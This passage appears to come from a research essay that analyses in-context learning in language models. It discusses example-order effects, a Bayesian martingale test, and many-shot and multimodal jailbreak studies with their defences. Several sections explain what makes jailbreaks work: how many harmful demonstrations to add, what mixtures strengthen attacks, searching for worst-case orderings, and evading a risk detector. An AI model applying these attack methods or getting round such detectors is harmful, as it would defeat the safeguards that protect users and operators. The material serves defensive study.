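Retrieval fits some of the evidence. Unusual wording could evoke a different task, and examples of negated reviews could evoke a task suited to them. The effect of the planted phrase is harder to explain with a single task vector, because the demonstrations determine the vector before the model reads the query, yet the model's answers changed only for queries containing the phrase. The vector would have to represent a compound task, such as classifying sentiment unless the phrase appears.

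### Worst cases and accidents

A search shows that a damaging prompt exists, but not how often one would occur by chance. Suppose L starts at −2.2, and a small random edit to one demonstration shifts it by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attacker picks the best of 100 possible edits to each demonstration, each chosen edit raises L by about 1.25. Two of these edits are enough to flip the answer, and eight raise L by about 10. Random edits to all eight demonstrations would partly cancel. Their total shift would have a standard deviation of 1.4 and would flip the answer only about 6% of the time. The same model can therefore be easy to attack and fairly safe from typing errors.

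The calculation assumes that the demonstrations' effects add up. If each effect instead shrank in proportion to the length of the prompt, the search would gain only 1.25 at any length. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B between two and eight altered demonstrations fits addition better. However, every demonstration in those prompts was altered, and the optimised tokens may also reinforce one another.

Wang and colleagues altered eight demonstrations of a textual-inference task and made LLaMA-7B fail on every query they had optimised against. With other queries, such demonstrations slightly raised average accuracy, from 63.9% to 65.3%. On film reviews, some of the harm carried over to other queries, lowering accuracy from 93.7% to 71.4%. Optimising against 15 queries at once lowered accuracy on other reviews to 55.3%. An attacker who can't see the query can therefore do serious damage on some tasks,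 but must search for changes that work on many queries.

Optimised wording can also be fragile. He et al. had GPT-4 paraphrase their altered film reviews before Llama-2-7B read them. Accuracy recovered from 20.4% to 80.2% when the alteration added extra tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when it substituted synonyms. Paraphrasing apparently removes irrelevant tokens but preserves much of the effect of changed words. To measure accidental harm directly, researchers would need to make random edits of the same size to the same demonstrations.

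Correct demonstrations can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attacker. Llama-2-7B classified 93.6% of the edited reviews correctly with no demonstrations, but only 48.0% with 32 ordinary demonstrations. The same failure could occur in an application that collects its examples from simple reviews and then receives more complicated ones.

Recent large models resist this kind of mismatch much better. With all 32 demonstrations edited, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B still classified over 99% of ordinary reviews correctly, whereas Gemma-4-2B fell to 83.2% and Qwen3.5-9B to 92.0%. But nobody had optimised those edits against the models, so these results don't show that a search for the most damaging edits would fail. The newest model in the optimised attacks described here is DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024. Chu and colleagues report a similar success rate on it and on the older OPT models.

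## Tests with opposing examples and changed order

Most of our film-review calculations assume that a correct label cancels a reversed one wherever the two appear in the prompt. If models work this way, developers can protect an application by adding correct demonstrations, and the order of the demonstrations has no effect. In experiments, correct demonstrations often cancel much less than reversed ones add, and an example's position can matter more than the number of examples that agree with it.

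### Whether order should matter

The simple Bayesian account treats demonstrations as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Ordinary gradient descent also gives the same result whatever their order.

Gradient descent that takes one example at a time behaves differently. Suppose all inputs are identical and each example moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward its label:

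new prediction = old prediction + 0.1 × (label − old prediction)

Starting from zero, eight labels of +1 followed by eight of −1 give a prediction of −0.32, and the opposite order gives +0.32. If half the labels in our short film prompt were reversed, the answer would depend entirely on which half came last. Copying can have a similar effect because the reader heads that Gao and Gao studied favour later labels.

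### Shuffling the same demonstrations

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to the order of examples. According to the summary in *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best orders came near the best performance of the time, while poor ones left models close to chance on film reviews and news topics.

Li and colleagues found smaller effects in newer models. They tested 15 models on prompts with 8 to 28 examples, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets. One of the models, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, was slightly more sensitive to the order of the examples than to which ones were used.

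The change in accuracy understates how many answers change, because a new order can correct some answers and make as many others wrong. These figures also describe random orders, whereas an attacker could search for a bad one. If accuracy across orders follows a bell curve, trying 128 orders and keeping the worst could lower it by about 5 points. The attacker would probably have to repeat the search for each task, since the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than average on another.

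*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders and found that, as the number of demonstrations grew, order mattered less on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks with worked solutions. A worked solution may affect how the model processes the next one, and a theory that treats in-context learning as a tally of independent examples cannot capture that effect.

### The martingale test

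Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for Bayesian inference in another way, without shuffling. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, they had models continue a series of observations, then checked whether the models' predictions drifted.

A Bayesian observer learns nothing, on average, from data it has made up. Suppose the observer initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After one head, it expects another with probability 2/3. If it now invents the next toss, the toss will be a head two times in three, raising the prediction to 3/4, and otherwise a tail, lowering it to 1/2. The average is unchanged:

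2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Predictions with this property form a martingale. Every Bayesian model of exchangeable data has the property, so a model without it is not doing exact Bayesian inference on such data. A predictor that jumped to 90% instead of 75% after two heads would raise its average prediction to 77% without any new evidence.

That predictor could still treat "head, tail" and "tail, head" identically, so shuffling its context would reveal nothing. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) makes the general point that ignoring the order of past examples is necessary but not sufficient for exchangeability.

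Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. Given 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when generating 50 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate check on coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian observer's as data accumulated.

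The long coin-toss runs are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it will lose track in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and concentrated on short continuations, so the failures on bell-curve data and patient records are stronger evidence. Those failures rule out exact Bayesian inference on those tasks, but a model can fail the test and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian observer.

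That is the reply of Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They measured how much worse a model predicts than the ideal observer, in bits of information per prediction. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.020 bits when there were two possible outcomes and 0.039 when there were four. (These figures include a 1% allowance for uniform guessing.)

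They also gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with eight demonstrations arranged in 16 orders. When they averaged the predictions over the orders, the model got 359 questions wrong, and on 319 of these no order produced the right answer. Order therefore changed the model's confidence more often than its answer.

Most of the order effect seems to come from the position numbers that mark each token's place in a transformer's input. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the numbering at every demonstration, the variance between orders fell by a factor of 21, and predictions got slightly worse. The same change made predictions much worse on a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, so a developer can't simply remove position information.

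A low average loss is less reassuring if an attacker chooses the order of the examples. In small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained on coin tosses, averaging over orders reduced the loss relative to the ideal observer to about 0.002 bits per token, but the worst order they sampled had a loss of 0.005 to 0.010. Specialized training can make order almost irrelevant. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling 20 examples hardly affected a model trained for Bayesian prediction, although nothing in its design forces it to ignore order.

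### Harmful and benign demonstrations together

The most direct test of the tally comes from Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, who studied models that read both images and text. They assume that a model has a harmful mode, with prior probability λ, and a safe mode. Take a prompt with *k* demonstrations, of which a share *r* is harmful. If each harmful one adds α to the log-odds of the harmful mode and each benign one subtracts β, then:

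log-odds of harmful mode = ln( λ / (1 − λ) ) + *k*( *r*α − (1 − *r*)β )

This is our formula for the film prompt when α and β are both 2.2 and λ is 1%. The second term is zero when the harmful share equals β/(α + β). Lengthening the prompt without changing the mixture strengthens the attack above that share and weakens it below. Even in the harmful mode, the model may not always comply, so the attack success rate can level off below 100%.

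Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They altered both the demonstrations and the query to make harmful answers more likely, which is why some attacks succeeded without any demonstrations. These are the success rates of their text attacks on two of the models. Unless the row varies it, the prompt has eight harmful demonstrations on four topics:

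| What varied | Settings | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful demonstrations | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 21.5%, 43.5%, 53.1%, 61.7% | 10.8%, 29.2%, 35.7%, 46.9% |
| Harmful share of eight demonstrations | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 25.8%, 38.5%, 50.3%, 53.1% | 12.2%, 28.6%, 34.8%, 35.7% |
| Strength of the alterations | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 46.7%, 53.1%, 62.3%, 68.8% | 34.6%, 35.7%, 46.5%, 51.6% |
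| Harmful topics covered | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 43.5%, 49.5%, 53.1%, 58.6% | 26.2%, 31.3%, 35.7%, 41.9% |

All four trends are in the predicted direction. To account for the effect of variety, Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty for demonstrations that repeat each other's evidence. The earlier arguments about broad dispositions and similarity to the query would also explain this effect.

In prompts this short, the number of harmful demonstrations mattered more than their share. Both rise together in the second row, but we can separate their effects by comparing that row with the first. Four harmful demonstrations alone succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B 43.5% of the time. Adding four benign ones halved the harmful share but lowered success only to 38.5%. For GPT-5.4, success fell from 29.2% to 28.6%. Doubling the harmful demonstrations from four to eight, without benign ones, raised success by 9.6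 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.5 points for GPT-5.4.

When we convert these success rates into log-odds, each harmful demonstration adds about 0.26 for Qwen3-VL-8B and each benign one subtracts about 0.05. Across the seven models, a benign demonstration offset between 2% and 36% of the effect of a harmful one, whereas our film-review calculation assumes 100%. At these rates, an attack on Qwen3-VL-8B would grow stronger with length if more than about one in six demonstrations were harmful.

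These estimates are rough because they treat an average over many queries as a single probability. The data may also contain an error. For image attacks, the standard deviations with no demonstrations match those with two harmful demonstrations out of eight to two decimal places on all seven models, and many of those for text attacks match in the same way. Independent runs would almost never produce this, so the comparison of number and share needs repeating.

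Zhang and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their measured success rates and used it to predict the rest, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. But the fitted formula adds separate terms for the number of harmful demonstrations, their share, their strength and their variety, whereas the formula they derived multiplies the prompt's length by a quantity that can be negative.

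The two formulas give different predictions for long prompts with few harmful demonstrations. At a fixed harmful share of 10%, our estimates for Qwen3-VL-8B imply that a longer prompt should weaken the attack. The fitted formula implies the opposite if, as the results suggest, its term for the number of harmful demonstrations is positive. No tested share was below 25%, so the good fit does not show which prediction is right.

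The evidence for two modes comes from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations during its responses. Zhang and colleagues fitted mixtures of one to four bell-shaped clusters to them and compared the fits using a score that penalises extra clusters. Two clusters gave the lowest, and so best, score of 96,813, against 100,323 for three and 100,988 for one. But refusals differ from compliant answers whatever mechanism produces them, so the two clusters do not show that the model weighs two hypotheses while it reads the demonstrations.

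Zhang and colleagues also spread the demonstrations over several turns of a conversation. Success rates followed the same trends, so they conclude that accumulated evidence matters and its timing does not. That conclusion goes too far, because they never changed the order of the demonstrations.

### What benign demonstrations cost

If benign demonstrations weaken an attack, an application could add some to every prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured how this affects performance on ordinary tasks without an attack. Eight benign demonstrations lowered the average score from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B, from 72.1 to 70.4 for the 8B model, and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the 2B model.

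They therefore built a defence that uses a separate detector to score each prompt's risk. The defence leaves low-risk prompts unchanged, refuses high-risk ones, and adds five benign demonstrations just before the query when the score is in between. With this defence, text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% without a defence and 36.5% when every prompt received benign demonstrations. The average score on ordinary tasks was 71.5 with the detector and 70.3 without it.

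The outright refusals account for part of the improvement, since attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time without them. That is still lower than when every prompt received benign demonstrations, but the detector version adds demonstrations to fewer prompts, so the demonstrations probably differed. Attackers who also tried to lower the detector's score raised the success rate of text attacks to 45.2%. Unlike adversarial training, this defence needs no retraining, but it cannot be more reliable than its detector.

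### Activations that drift toward compliance

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues placed increasing numbers of harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request. They recorded the activation at the request's last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and plotted it on the two axes along which a mixture of harmful and harmless requests varied most. After one demonstration, the request lay among the harmful ones. With 2, 4 and 8, it moved steadily toward the harmless ones, and with 16 it formed a separate cluster on their side.

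They read this drift as implicit fine-tuning, in which the demonstrations have the same effect as training steps on harmful examples. In their derivation, the activation shifts by approximately:

(η/N) × sum of the pushes from the N demonstrations

Each push is the change that one training step on that demonstration would cause, and η is the step size. Dividing by N is a problem because the drift grows with N. If every demonstration pushes the activation by one unit in the same direction, the average push is one unit whether there are 1 or 16 demonstrations. If the pushes vary, averaging over more of them makes the clusters tighter but doesn't move their expected centre.

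The explanation could work if the network adds the pushes without dividing by their number, as our earlier gradient-descent calculation did with its fixed step size. Chen and colleagues give another equation that adds one small weight change per token, but it relies on the identity from *Learning without training*. That identity holds for any text and does not imply that the changes resemble training.

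Other accounts also predict a drift, because a Bayesian model's activations should move as its posterior changes, and a task vector should move as demonstrations accumulate. To link the drift to harmful content rather than to the prompt's length or layout, we would also need to know how much drift 16 harmless demonstrations cause on the same request.

### One refusal after the query

If harmful demonstrations act as harmful training, Chen and colleagues reason, a good demonstration should push the other way. Their defence adds a single fixed example, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, after the user's query. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this refusal in different positions. The requests come from HarmBench and from AdvBench, a similar collection:

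| Attack | No defence | Refusal at the start | In the middle | After the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many harmful demonstrations, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Many harmful demonstrations, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Gradual escalation, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0% |
| Gradual escalation, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0% |

On HarmBench, the defence lowered the success rate of attacks with many harmful demonstrations from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues say these results used 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they give Qwen's undefended rate at 32 as 22.0%, and it reaches 39.5% only with longer prompts. Qwen's improvement at 32 is therefore probably smaller, though still large. With the defence, success rates stayed low up to 256 demonstrations.

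A running tally with equal weights cannot produce these results. If 32 harmful demonstrations and one refusal each push equally hard, with the refusal pushing in the opposite direction, 94% of the harmful shift remains after averaging. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal pushes much harder because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations. They did not measure this difference in strength, and a stronger push alone would make the refusal equally effective in every position. But on the first attack in the table, the refusal lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.2 at the start, 0.9 in the middle and 3.7 after the query.

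The Bayesian account gives another reason for an asymmetry. A model that has inferred "this assistant never refuses" should abandon that idea after a single refusal, however many compliant answers came before. But by this argument, the refusal should have the same effect at the start of the prompt as at the end.

A general preference for recent examples does not explain the results either. For the last example to outweigh 32 others of equal strength, each example would have to count less than half as much as the one after it. Using more than a few harmful demonstrations would then make almost no difference. But the attack's success rate on undefended Qwen rose from 22.0% with 32 demonstrations to 39.5% with 256. The refusal must therefore be stronger than a harmful demonstration, or have a special effect because it comes after the query.

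Chen and colleagues propose that the refusal pulls the query's activation back toward the harmful side. This can't happen in the order they use, because the refusal comes after the query, and in models of this kind a token receives information only from earlier tokens. The refusal can only affect later tokens, including those of the reply. The model may be treating the refusal as its latest decision and repeating it.

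The same refusal barely affected harmless questions, which counts against that explanation too. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. On two sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, its refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. The original question evidently still affects whether the model answers.

Placing the refusal directly before the query would help to separate these explanations, because it would be recent and could still change the query's activations. Chen and colleagues compared only the start, the middle and the position after the query. Zhang and colleagues put five benign demonstrations directly before the query, which lowered the success rate of text attacks only from 53.1% to 36.5%. They used different models and attacks, but the modest result suggests that the refusal may need to come after the query.

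### Demonstrations added to a safety prompt

Refusal examples can also make a model less safe. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined demonstrations with two kinds of safety instruction. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe assistant, while a task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe answers. They added either three ordinary questions with answers or three refusals of harmful requests. The table shows how much each addition changed the share of safe responses to AdvBench requests under six kinds of jailbreak attack, in percentage points:

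| Model | Role prompt, ordinary answers | Role prompt, refusals | Task prompt, ordinary answers | Task prompt, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

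Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, but the evidence for the harm to task prompts is stronger. Their average gains for role prompts, 2.0 and 2.2 points, exclude the reasoning model, while their averages for task prompts include it. Across all five models, the gain for role prompts disappears. Averaged over four sets of requests, all four combinations made the models less safe by 0.6 to 4.0 points, though the effect varied widely between models.

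They attribute the harm to extra text drawing the model's attention away from the safety instruction, but they did not measure attention. Both kinds of instruction come before the demonstrations in their setup, so both should lose attention in the same way. The result for refusals is also hard to reconcile with a Bayesian tally, in which three refusals should count as evidence for safe behaviour under either instruction.

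The attacks may partly explain why these results differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used tricks such as assigning the model an unscrupulous role or demanding that it begin with an agreeable phrase, so the prompt contained no harmful demonstrations for the refusals to offset. The refusals also came before the attack and were responses to plainly worded requests. A model could learn from them to refuse plain requests without learning to refuse disguised ones, much as Claude 2.0 learned little about deceptive requests from demonstrations that were all about discrimination.
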